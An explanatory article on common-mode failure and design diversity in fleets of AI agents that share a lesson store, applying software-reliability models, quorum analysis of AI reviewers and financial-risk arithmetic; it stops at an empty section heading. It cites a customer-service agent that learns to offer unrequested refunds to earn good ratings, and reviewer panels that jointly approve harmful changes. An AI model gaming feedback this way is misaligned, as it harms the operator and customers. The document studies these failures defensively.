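# Common-mode failure and design diversity in fleets of agents that share what they learn

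## Pooled agent lessons and the idea of common-mode failure

Common-mode failure is when several components fail together in the same way, usually from one shared cause. Engineers have long worried about it in nuclear power, aviation and railway signalling, because a spare that fails along with the original gives no protection. One long-standing remedy is design diversity, which means building the redundant components differently so that they do not share the same faults. The problem now also affects AI agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Companies deploy such agents in fleets (many instances doing similar work for one operator or product), and they increasingly let a whole fleet read and write a common memory of what its members have learned.

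*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past cases and the feedback they earned. The agent learns that refunds correlate with good feedback and begins offering them to customers who never asked for one. That example involves a single agent, but suppose a company runs a thousand instances that share one memory. One instance saves the line "offer a refund early to get a good rating", and the other 999 retrieve it the next time a customer complains. No instance has broken down in the ordinary sense, since each has a working model and working tools and follows the guidance it retrieved. By evening there are needless refunds in every queue, and comparing the agents with one another doesn't reveal the error because they are all making it.

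### How a lesson store works

*Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), points out that developers have usually built agents to reset after each task. With a reset, a mistake ends with the session. An agent that keeps records can carry the mistake into situations it no longer fits, and Ding and colleagues warn that persistence turns passing errors into long-lived ones that affect a whole system.

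A lesson is a rule, summary, skill or worked example that the agent draws from past tasks and saves for later use. The lesson store is the memory that holds these lessons, outside the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). Lessons change only the text the model reads before acting, not the model itself.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, runs such a store in production, and GitHub (2026) has described the cycle in detail:

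1. An agent runs a task. In GitHub's example, it reviews a proposed code change and notices that the same version number appears in three files.
2. It extracts a lesson, namely that the three numbers must match.
3. It writes the lesson to the store through a dedicated tool, along with a reason and citations to the exact lines of code.
4. When an agent starts a new session on the same repository, the software retrieves the most recent lessons and puts them into the prompt.
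5. The agent checks the cited lines. If the code contradicts the lesson, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lesson holds up and proves useful, the agent may store it again, which refreshes its date.

GitHub's documentation lists the cloud coding agent, the code reviewer and the command-line tool as users of this shared memory store. In March 2026, GitHub switched the memory on by default for individual paying subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

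The checking step works because the lesson is about code, which can be inspected. The refund lesson has no file to compare it with, and better record-keeping would not catch it either. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write to a fleet's memory by five fields: the writing agent, the content, the scope (who may see it), the time and the provenance (the record of where it came from). It then lists four ways such a memory fails: agents see entries they have no right to see, agents keep reading outdated entries, the memory holds contradictory entries, or nobody can trace an entry to its origin. A lesson can be false without involving any of these failures.

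A wrong rule can also lead agents to learn it again. It shapes what an agent does, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the next round of extraction can draw the same rule from that record. In the refund case, every customer pleased by an unrequested refund adds support for the lesson. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Deleting the original rule does not undo it, because the records made under its influence remain, and so may other rules derived from them. The paper's direct evidence for error reproduction consists of associations between earlier and later rules, which are consistent with the mechanism but do not prove it.

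The main reason to pool lessons is that it works. In a GitHub test, developers merged 90 percent of its coding agent's proposed changes when the agent had the memory and 83 percent when it did not. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, quotes the Japanese company Rakuten as reporting 97 percent fewer first-pass errors. Both figures come from companies promoting a product, and both measure the benefit of having a memory rather than of sharing one.

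Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, isolated the effect of sharing lessons. They gave each user a separate agent and compared agents that drew only on their own user's history with agents that could also draw on lessons from other users. On a web-navigation benchmark, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. It helped most where an agent had little relevant experience of its own. The gain is modest but consistent, and an operator who splits up a lesson store to make it safer risks losing some of it.

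### Redundancy, and the faults that copies share

Redundancy means installing more components than the task strictly needs, so that one can cover for another. A common arrangement runs three copies and takes the majority answer. Suppose each copy has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen input it must handle, of 1 in 100. Suppose also that the copies satisfy failure independence: one copy's failure on an input tells an observer nothing about whether another fails on it. The majority then goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, and the chance of that is

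3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 3 in 10,000. If the voter itself never fails, three mediocre components have produced a system more than thirty times as reliable as any of them.

Independence is a tolerable approximation for random hardware faults, because the same part usually does not wear out in two units at the same moment. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) remark in *Modelling software design diversity* that complete independence rarely if ever occurs in practice.

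The approximation does not hold for design faults. Littlewood and colleagues describe a program by its failure set, which is all the inputs it handles wrongly. The program will fail on any of these inputs whenever the same circumstances recur, until somebody removes the fault. Identical copies have the same failure set, so if 1 input in 100 belongs to it, three copies given the same input all fail on 1 input in 100. The vote on those inputs is unanimous but wrong, so the two extra copies provide no protection against the fault.

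Identical copies can sometimes survive a design fault if each receives slightly different data or runs slightly out of step with the others, because many software failures occur only with an exact combination of input and internal state.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a common-cause failure in its 2022 glossary as the failure of two or more components from a single event or cause. It reserves "common-mode" for cases where the components also fail in the same manner. If an earthquake cracks a pump and cuts a cable, the failures have a common cause but different modes. When a thousand agents give away the same refund, the failures share both a cause and a mode.

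Testing could in principle find design faults before they matter, but demonstrating high reliability takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure probability no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 test demands without failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Design diversity is another approach. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the late 1970s, separate teams write programs for the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some projects only keep the teams apart and rely on them to make different mistakes. Others use forced diversity, requiring the teams to use different languages, methods or tools.

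Design diversity helps only to the extent that versions fail on different inputs. Two programs written in different languages by different teams may still fail on the same ones. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) separates a weak assumption behind the method from a strong one. The weak assumption is that separate development produces different faults, which makes coincident failures (two or more versions failing on the same input) less likely. The strong assumption is that versions fail independently, so the chance that two fail together is the product of their separate chances. An experiment with 27 separately written programs rejected the strong assumption, but the weak one could still hold.

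### From program versions to agent fleets

In the analogy with fleets, agent instances correspond to program versions, and the shared lesson store corresponds to the common specification, the one document that every team reads. The voter's role is filled by a majority vote among agents, a reviewing agent or a person who signs off.

Fleet operators should be concerned about faults that come from a shared specification. In most of the early experiments that Bishop reviews, a sizeable share of the faults were similar across versions, mainly because of the specification. Where it was incomplete or ambiguous, programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same wrong guess. Keeping the teams apart could not prevent these faults, because every team worked from the same specification.

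A lesson store is in one respect more dangerous than a specification. People write and review a specification, and they send any correction to every team. Agents write the lesson store continually, so one agent's mistake can become part of what the others read, possibly without human review. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews the sessions of many agents, extracts patterns and reorganises their memory. The operator can approve the changes first or let them take effect automatically.

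The analogy with N-version programming is loosest at the voter. N-version programs all receive the same input, so a voter can compare their outputs. Agents in a fleet mostly receive different inputs. One handles a billing complaint while another handles a lost parcel, and nobody compares their answers. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this sort, each acting alone in its own environment and sharing only a global memory. For such agents, common-mode failure means many separate harms at about the same time, rather than wrong answers outvoting a correct one.

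Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1 percent chance of mishandling their work on a given day. If they fail independently, the operator sees about ten failures a day and almost never more than twenty-five. If instead every failure comes from one shared lesson that misleads all the agents on 1 day in 100, the average is still ten a day, but all thousand failures happen on the same day and the other ninety-nine days have none.

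Whether the second pattern is worse depends on the kind of harm. A thousand small refunds cost the same whether they happen on one day or over a hundred days. But if staff can restore only ten corrupted customer databases a day, a thousand corrupted at once would take a hundred days to restore, while the same number spread over a hundred days could be restored as they occurred. Pooling also usually lowers the average loss, since good lessons prevent ordinary mistakes. An operator may therefore be trading frequent small losses for rare large ones, and a benchmark that reports only average success will show the improvement but not the risk of large losses.

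Working on different tasks gives agents some protection from a shared false lesson, much as slightly different inputs give identical programs some protection from a shared fault. A false lesson about an obscure file format harms only the agents that handle that format. The refund lesson can harm nearly every service agent, because nearly all of them handle complaints.

Some designs vote on lessons as they enter the shared store, rather than on the agents' outputs. In the system of Liao and colleagues, each completed episode counts as at most one vote for or against a candidate lesson, and the lesson becomes global only if its score passes a threshold. The score is a Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true rate of support that penalises small samples. At a one-sided 5 percent level, five favourable episodes out of five give a score of about 0.65, and fifty out of fifty give about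 0.95. This is a sensible guard against flukes, but the formula treats the episodes as independent trials, an assumption that is no safer here than in voting on outputs. If fifty agents made the same misjudgement because they run on the same model, or because they had all read an earlier version of the lesson, the score would still be about 0.95.

### What the agents have in common

Agents in a fleet can share a model and a harness as well as lessons. The harness is what developers call the software around the model: the tools, workflow and standing prompts. These categories adapt those of Shao and colleagues, who divide an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow.

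The refund problem could begin in the model, the harness or the store. Training may have left the model too eager to please. The harness may present customer ratings as the only measure of success. Or one bad line may have entered the store by accident. In that case, deleting the line and whatever agents have since derived from it fixes the problem. If the cause is the model or the ratings, the agents will probably write the line again.

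The model, the harness and the lessons also differ in how widely they are shared and how quickly they change. Many operators, including competitors, use the same model, and its weights change only when its developer trains or releases a new version. A fleet's operator can change the harness with a software update. Lessons are usually shared less widely (a Copilot lesson about one repository never leaves that repository), but they can change within minutes, without anyone deciding to release anything.

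Calling a fleet diverse means little without specifying what differs. If an operator connects models from three developers to one lesson store, the models vary but the lessons are still shared. Dividing the store into partitions, and limiting which agents can read or write each one, separates the lessons. But if every partition relies on one model family (models from one developer that share a lineage of training data, methods or weights), agents in different partitions may independently draw the same wrong lesson from similar cases.

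## Probability models of why separate versions fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically that separately developed programs tend to fail together even if their developers work in perfect isolation, because some inputs are harder than others.

### Hard inputs and easy inputs

The Eckhardt-Lee model treats both the input and the program as random draws. Common inputs are more likely to be drawn than rare ones. The program is drawn from the population of all programs that developers might have written for the same specification. Nobody could list that population, but the idea is reasonable because a different team, or the same team at a different time, would have written a somewhat different program with somewhat different faults.

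The difficulty function θ gives the difficulty of each input x, which is the probability that a program drawn at random from those that might have been written fails on x. If θ(x) is 0.3, 30 percent of those programs get x wrong. For a fleet, θ(x) would be the chance that an agent set up in the operator's usual way mishandles case x.

A program's average probability of failure on demand is E[θ], where E stands for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Now suppose two teams develop a program each, in complete isolation. In the model this means that the two programs are independent draws from the population. On any given input x, one program's failure then says nothing about the other's, and both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

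P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

(E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would both fail if they failed independently. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same on every input that can occur. So the versions fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

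Two programs can fail independently on each input and still not fail independently across all inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and somebody picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If one coin lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, if one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

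The effect is slight for the coins because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. In software the spread can be much wider in relative terms, since nearly every program handles most inputs correctly and a few inputs defeat many programs. Suppose 1 percent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. The average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, and redundancy performs as follows:

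| Arrangement | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two versions, system fails only if both do | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| Three versions, majority vote | 0.0075% | 0.5% |

The pair fails a hundred times as often as independence predicts, though still half as often as one version. A majority vote among three versions fails as often as one version does. On each hard input, each version independently has a one-half chance of being wrong, so the majority is also wrong half the time. The same is true for any larger odd number of versions.

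Adding versions to a majority vote reduces failures on inputs with a difficulty below 0.5 and increases them on inputs with a difficulty above 0.5. If the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.6, a single version would fail on 0.6 percent of all inputs and a vote of three on 0.648 percent, and the figure would rise towards 1 percent as more versions were added. When nearly every agent follows a false lesson, the cases it covers have a difficulty well above 0.5, so polling more agents with the same lesson makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

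Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail and nearly 99 percent of inputs cause no failures. The average program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. A vote of five versions cuts this rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas assuming independence predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five predicted by assuming independence. They had no data on real difficulty functions and chose this one because its shape seemed plausible, so the example shows that the independence calculation can be badly wrong but doesn't establish how wrong it usually is.

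Two programs can tend to fail on the same inputs even when their developers share no misunderstanding. Bishop describes one cause, error masking. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of several conditions holds, and two programs contain unrelated faults, each of which sometimes gets a condition wrong. If another condition is true, the alarm sounds anyway and hides both faults, so they can show only on the fraction of inputs, P₀, where all the other conditions are false. If the internal errors occur independently with probabilities a and b, the programs visibly fail at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and they fail together at rate abP₀. This joint rate is 1/P₀ times the product of the separate rates, so if P₀ is 1 in 10, the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop notes that any calculation that condenses many values into a few will mask errors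 to some degree.

### Different methods with different hard inputs

In the Eckhardt-Lee model both teams draw from the same population, so what is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption to represent forced diversity. If one team must use method A and the other method B, each method has its own difficulty function. The same reasoning then gives

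P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so in this model the versions can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

The clearest case is when the hard inputs don't overlap. Suppose method A has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs, method B has a difficulty of 0.5 on a different 1 percent, and both have zero difficulty elsewhere. Each version then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, both versions would fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they never fail together, because at least one of them is certain to be right on every input. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*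 (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some pairings of human-written programs with programs from language models did fail together less often than independence predicts.

The example also shows that independence is a demanding standard. The two sets of hard inputs can overlap only as much as chance would produce, which here is 1 percent of each set. If they overlap by 2 percent, the pair fails together twice as often as independence predicts, even though 98 percent of the inputs that are hard for one method are not hard for the other. If they overlap by half, the pair fails together fifty times as often as independence predicts. Forced diversity that falls short of independence can still greatly reduce joint failures. At 2 percent overlap, the joint failure rate is 0.005 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for two versions made by the same method.

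Littlewood and Miller proved that mixing methods is the better bet under a fairly simple condition. Suppose a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions have the same expected rate of joint failure. Then a mixed pair does at least as well as either. This follows from the fact that a square is never negative. Averaging (θ_A − θ_B)² over inputs gives

2E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²],

and if the two terms on the right are equal, the mixed pair's failure rate on the left can't exceed either of them. For larger systems in which one correct version is enough, and with methods that are equally good and equally different from one another, it pays to spread the versions evenly. With five versions and three methods, Littlewood and colleagues report, AABBC is a better design than AAABC.

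If the methods are not of equal quality, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions from the better method. Suppose we pair method A, which has a difficulty of 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs, with a method C that fails mostly on other inputs but so often overall that its difficulty on A's hard inputs is 0.6. The mixed pair fails together on 0.3 percent of inputs, while two A versions would do so on 0.25 percent. An operator who adds a much weaker model to a fleet for variety could therefore make joint failures more common.

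A majority vote can fail more often when its programs are made by different methods. Suppose the inputs x, y and z each make up 0.1 percent of demand. Programs made by method A always fail on x and y, those made by B on y and z, and those made by C on z and x. Any single program fails on 0.2 percent of demand, and so does a vote among three programs made by the same method. A vote among one program from each method fails on 0.3 percent, because two of the three programs fail on each of the three inputs. If one correct program were enough, as in a shutdown system that any channel can trigger, the mixed trio would never fail. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix in a two-out-of-three vote without assuming conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

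### How many independent agents a group is worth

A common way to summarise dependence is to convert a group of n agents into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and n_eff is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

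Twenty agents with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 5. For a correlation ρ, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Once a fleet is moderately large, lowering the correlation helps far more than adding agents.

This holds for averages, such as the mean of several numerical forecasts, but is only a loose guide for votes. In the Eckhardt-Lee model, the correlation between two versions' failures is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. For the example in the table, the correlation is about 0.5, so three versions count as 1.5 independent ones. Voting gave no gain in that example, although a count of 1.5 suggests some.

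Suppose instead that every program fails on 0.25 percent of inputs and all other inputs have a difficulty of 0.25 percent. The average failure rate and the correlation are almost exactly the same as before, so three versions again count as 1.5. But a majority vote now fails on about 0.25 percent of inputs, half as often as before. Eckhardt and Lee doubted, for much this reason, that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together. An average correlation is least informative about the rare inputs on which all versions fail.

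### When it helps to keep developers apart

Both models assume that developers work in isolation, but real teams receive the same corrections to the specification, run the same tests and face the same deadline. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the models to cover such common influences, meaning any uncertain event or choice that affects both developments. A common influence can make versions fail dependently even on a single fixed input x. The probability that both fail on x is then θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) plus another covariance, which reflects how far the influence makes x harder or easier for both teams at once.

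A shared lesson store is a common influence in this sense. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the store acquires a false lesson about some kind of case, and that agents fail on such cases if they have read the lesson and otherwise succeed. Two agents with the same store both fail with probability 10 percent. If each has its own store, and each store independently has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a false lesson, each agent still fails with probability 10 percent, but both fail with probability 1 percent.

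Salako and Strigini call this change decoupling. They proved that if two developments follow the same process, decoupling them never raises the expected rate of joint failure and usually lowers it. The theorem generalises a result from Popov and Littlewood (2004), *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which studied how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also leave the versions less diverse. For the same amount of testing, generating a separate set of test cases for each version is better in expectation than running both on one set. The theorem does not support simply cancelling the shared tests, which can be expected to make both versions worse.

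The same limit applies to splitting a lesson store. Strict decoupling would give each group of agents a store as good as the one they shared. In practice, a smaller store draws on fewer cases, and the web-navigation results of Hu and colleagues suggest that agents would lose some useful lessons. Suppose the split raises each store's chance of misleading its agents from 10 to 20 percent. The chance that two agents from different groups both fail still drops from 10 to 4 percent, but each agent fails twice as often. That is a good trade if one agent checks the other's work. If the agents serve different customers and nobody compares them, the operator gets more failures overall, but they coincide less often.

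When the two developments follow different processes, decoupling can help or hurt. It helps if the shared influence pushes both teams the same way on every input, whatever the other influences are. A deadline is a likely example, since extra time should make every input easier for both teams. Decoupling hurts if the influence helps one team on exactly the inputs where it hinders the other. Salako and Strigini give the example of a manager who lets two teams choose their own algorithms but insists that the choices differ. This requirement makes the teams dependent, but it is meant to make them less likely to fail on the same input.

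Some shared influences are worth having even though they make failures more alike. A correction to the specification may spread one view of the problem to every team, but it also removes a fault that all of them would otherwise have built in. Salako and Strigini conclude that isolating the teams completely is not always the best compromise. They also show that Littlewood and Miller's case for mixing equally good methods still holds when the teams share influences. So an operator who can't split the lesson store may still have reason to vary the models that read it, provided that two copies of one model would be about as reliable together as two copies of the other.

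### What the models leave unmeasured

These theorems are inequalities, so they can show that an outcome is possible or that one policy is at least as good as another, but not how much better it is. The size of the gain depends on the covariance, and calculating that directly requires the difficulty of each input under each method. Estimating θ(x) for even one input means running many separately developed programs on it, and no ordinary software project has that many. Agent operators are somewhat better placed because they can cheaply run many agents on the same case, but they learn the difficulty only of cases they think to test.

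The results are also averages over all the systems that might have been built, but an operator has only one. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen pair fails together on an average of 0.37 percent of demands. But two of the programs share exactly the same faults and fail together on 0.85 percent, while a third program never fails on the same input as either of them. An operator with one pair can't tell from the average which kind it is.

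Diversity can also help more than the average failure probability shows. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version only halves that average but makes the failure probability an assessor can claim with 99 percent confidence ten times lower. This would happen if the better versions all shared a few faults while the worse ones had extra faults scattered over different inputs. The second version would then mainly protect against an unusually bad first one.

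Testing can estimate part of the missing covariance. Littlewood and colleagues propose dividing inputs into classes, measuring each version's failure rate within each class, multiplying the two rates, and averaging the products over the classes. In the example from the table, suppose all the hard inputs belong to a recognisable class that makes up 10 percent of demand. Each version fails on 5 percent of that class, so the estimated rate of joint failure is 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.025 percent. This is ten times the naive figure of 0.0025 percent and a tenth of the true 0.25 percent. Failures are usually positively correlated within a class too, so no one should claim a lower rate for the pair than this estimate, and the true rate may well be higher.

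Which failures count as dependent is hard to decide because the answer varies with how difficulty is modelled. In the Eckhardt-Lee model, every coincident failure beyond chance comes from differences in difficulty between inputs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a flexible enough model of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint failure as independent failures on inputs of varying difficulty. In their analysis of 72 language models and about 14,000 exam questions, apparent correlations between models shrank sharply once some questions were allowed to be harder than others, and a few turned slightly negative.

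That doesn't settle whether the models share weaknesses, because the analysis infers each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because the analysis counted any question the whole family got wrong as hard. The excess correlation reappeared as they added models from other developers, some of which got those questions right.

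How a joint failure is classified matters for the remedy, though not for the size of the operator's loss. Replacing half the fleet with another developer's model may help a lot if a case is hard for only one model family, but it won't help if the case is hard for every available model. An operator that has only ever run one family can't tell from its own failure records which of these situations it is in.

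## Models that count shared sources instead of agents

An operator can examine the sources its agents rely on even when its failure records don't show which weaknesses the agents share. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as deleting a copy of a database. The method traces each reviewer's judgement back to the data, documents and tools behind it, then finds the smallest number of faults in those sources that could affect enough reviewers to approve a bad change. This count requires no failure probabilities, so an operator can make it before anything has gone wrong.

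An earlier paper, He and Yu's *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), explains why ordinary voting protocols leave this gap. Distributed computing protocols can reach agreement even if some machines lie or crash, but they assume that the remaining machines judge correctly. An AI reviewer can authenticate itself, answer on time and follow every voting rule, yet still approve a harmful change, and a whole panel can do the same together. Extra reviewers help only if measurements show that large groups of them have become less likely to approve the same harmful change.

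### Fault domains and the structural cut

The model starts from a list of source faults, such as a stale data feed, a corrupted document or a tool that returns wrong values. Each fault has a fault domain, which is the set of reviewers it can reach. Each reviewer also has a private fault that reaches nobody else. The structural cut is the smallest number of faults whose domains together contain enough reviewers to approve the change.

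In He and Yu's main example, five reviewers vote and any three approvals are enough. One fault, a stale feed of monitoring data, reaches three reviewers, enough to decide the vote, so the cut is 1. If all five had separate sources, the cut would be 3. More generally, if a change needs m approvals and no fault reaches more than r reviewers, the cut is at least m/r, rounded up, and at most m.

Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the cut, because the three who read the stale feed can still approve the change by themselves. The cut can fall if the new reviewers bring in a source that reaches more of the panel.

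Under a majority rule, by contrast, the number of approvals required grows with the panel. Adding four agents, each with its own source, changes the rule from 3 of 5 to 5 of 9 and raises the cut from 1 to 3, because it now takes two faults besides the stale feed to produce five approvals. If the new agents all read the stale feed too, the cut stays at 1, and He and Yu prove that this can happen in a panel of any size. An operator could instead require all five original agents to approve, which also gives a cut of 3, but then one mistaken objection would block a sound change.

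Using different models does not protect against a corrupted source that they all read. Three models from three developers that read one feed have a cut of 1. Three copies of one model with separate feeds have a cut of 2 when two approvals are enough, but only if the list of faults is confined to evidence. If the list includes a flaw in the model itself, the cut drops to 1 because all three copies share that flaw. Varying the sources and varying the models protect against different faults, and the cut reflects only the faults listed, so this comparison does not show that varying the sources is better.

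The cut also depends on how far back the tracing goes. Two reviewers who query separate services appear to have two sources, but they have only one if both services draw on the same database. Discovering a shared ancestor can lower the cut but never raise it. A high cut may therefore mean that the sources are separate or that nobody has traced them back far enough.

Lessons are especially hard to trace because agents derive them from other agents' work. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable agent skills, gives the example of one model that writes a skill, infers the skill's purpose, generates test examples and judges the results. Several favourable assessments can then rest on one misreading of the goal. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count sources instead of agents, so five agents that rely on one physical source of measurements count as one, and a single agent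 with separate proofs from three sources counts as three.

A similar result about juries predates language models. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all respond to one body of evidence. They prove that the majority's accuracy then approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in 1 trial in 20, accuracy levels off at 95 percent as the jury grows.

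### What the cut assumes, and how far anyone has tested it

He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many faults as the cut, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. Approving an unsafe change always counts as a mistaken judgement.
2. Every mistaken approval traces back to at least one fault on the list.
3. The map of sources leaves out no reviewer that a fault can reach.

The second and third together require complete knowledge of the sources, which few operators have. Operators can log which lessons an agent retrieved, but they usually cannot see what data a commercial model learned from. He and Yu recommend treating any unknown connection as shared. This avoids overstating the protection, but an operator who knows little will get a cut of 1 almost everywhere and learn nothing about which arrangement is safer.

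Even with perfect knowledge, the cut counts faults without measuring how likely they are. Two independent sources that each fail on 1 day in 10 both fail on 1 day in 100. A single source that fails on 1 day in 10,000 is a hundred times safer, even though its cut is 1 and the pair's is 2. Even when the cut is high, reviewers with separate, accurate sources can make the same mistake on a hard case, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described.

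The tests so far are simulations. He and Yu modeled each reviewer as a random draw with a high probability of approving an unsafe change if its source was faulty. Under a two-of-three vote with one shared faulty source, the panel approved 97.3 percent of unsafe changes when all reviewers carried the same model label and 96.8 percent when they carried three different labels. With separate sources, only one of them faulty, it approved 6.7 percent. These results follow from the programmed probabilities, so they check the software and the formulas but are not evidence of how language models behave. Separating the sources also raised disagreement among reviewers from about 26 to 91 percent, which can help an operator detect a fault as well as outvote it.

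He and Yu also designed a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models but report no results from it. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a database copy that is still serving three queries. One monitoring source wrongly reports that the copy is idle, while two others correctly report that it is in use. Running the tasks would show how often models approve the deletion when they see only the faulty report.

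*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from groups of three models that voted on 200 radiology questions. All three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9 percent of questions without reference material and on 6.5 percent when they all read the same retrieved passages, a difference of about one question in 200. Nobody had corrupted the passages, so the experiment shows the effect of an ordinary shared source, not a false one.

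### A shock that fleet size does not dilute

The structural cut concerns agents that vote on one decision. Most agents in a fleet work on separate tasks, so the question for them is how their losses add up. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats this as a financial risk problem. Nagaraj and Lee both work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their personal views.

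A bank that makes many unrelated loans can rely on its losses averaging out. To see whether a fleet can do the same, Nagaraj and Lee write the loss from agent k as

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k.

Here ξ_k is the agent's own loss, unrelated to the other agents' losses. J is a common shock, which equals M with probability p and is otherwise zero, and a_k is the agent's exposure to it. The shock could be a bad model update or a false lesson that every agent reads from a lesson store. As the fleet grows, the average of the agents' own losses approaches its mean, μ. The shock does not average out, because it hits every agent in the same period.

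To capture bad periods, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst share of periods. If that share is q, the shock is no more frequent than q, and the average exposure is 1, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is

Mp/q + μ.

In their example, agents' own losses average 0.15, and a shock that adds 1 to each agent's loss occurs in 3 percent of periods, so the overall average loss is 0.18. The worst 5 percent of periods are the 3 percent with a shock, when the average loss is 1.15, and another 2 percent without one, when it is 0.15. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss across these worst periods, is 0.75 whether the fleet has ten thousand agents or a million. Without the shock, it would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew.

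The parameters are illustrative, and the important one is the hardest to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee note, an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide event, or none. Insurers face a similar difficulty. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from the failure of an upstream AI provider.

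A fleet can face this kind of risk even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that imitate one another, so that each adds a fraction λ of its peers' average loss to its own. The fleet's average loss becomes μ/(1 − λ), where μ is the average loss without imitation. If μ is 0.15 and λ rises from 0.1 in calm periods to 0.6 under stress, the fleet's average loss rises from 0.167 to 0.375, and adding more agents does not reduce this increase. The result depends on agents deferring to their peers more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

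They also model failures that spread from one agent to the next. Let β be the average number of agents to which each compromised agent passes the problem. If β is above 1, one bad agent in a large fleet can start an outbreak that reaches a fraction S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

For β = 2, S is about 80 percent, so dividing the fleet into four equal, isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20 percent of the fleet. The limit does not hold if an attacker starts outbreaks in several groups. It also fails if messages alone can sustain an outbreak and the operator separates the groups' tools and passwords but lets agents message other groups freely.

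### The arithmetic of partitions

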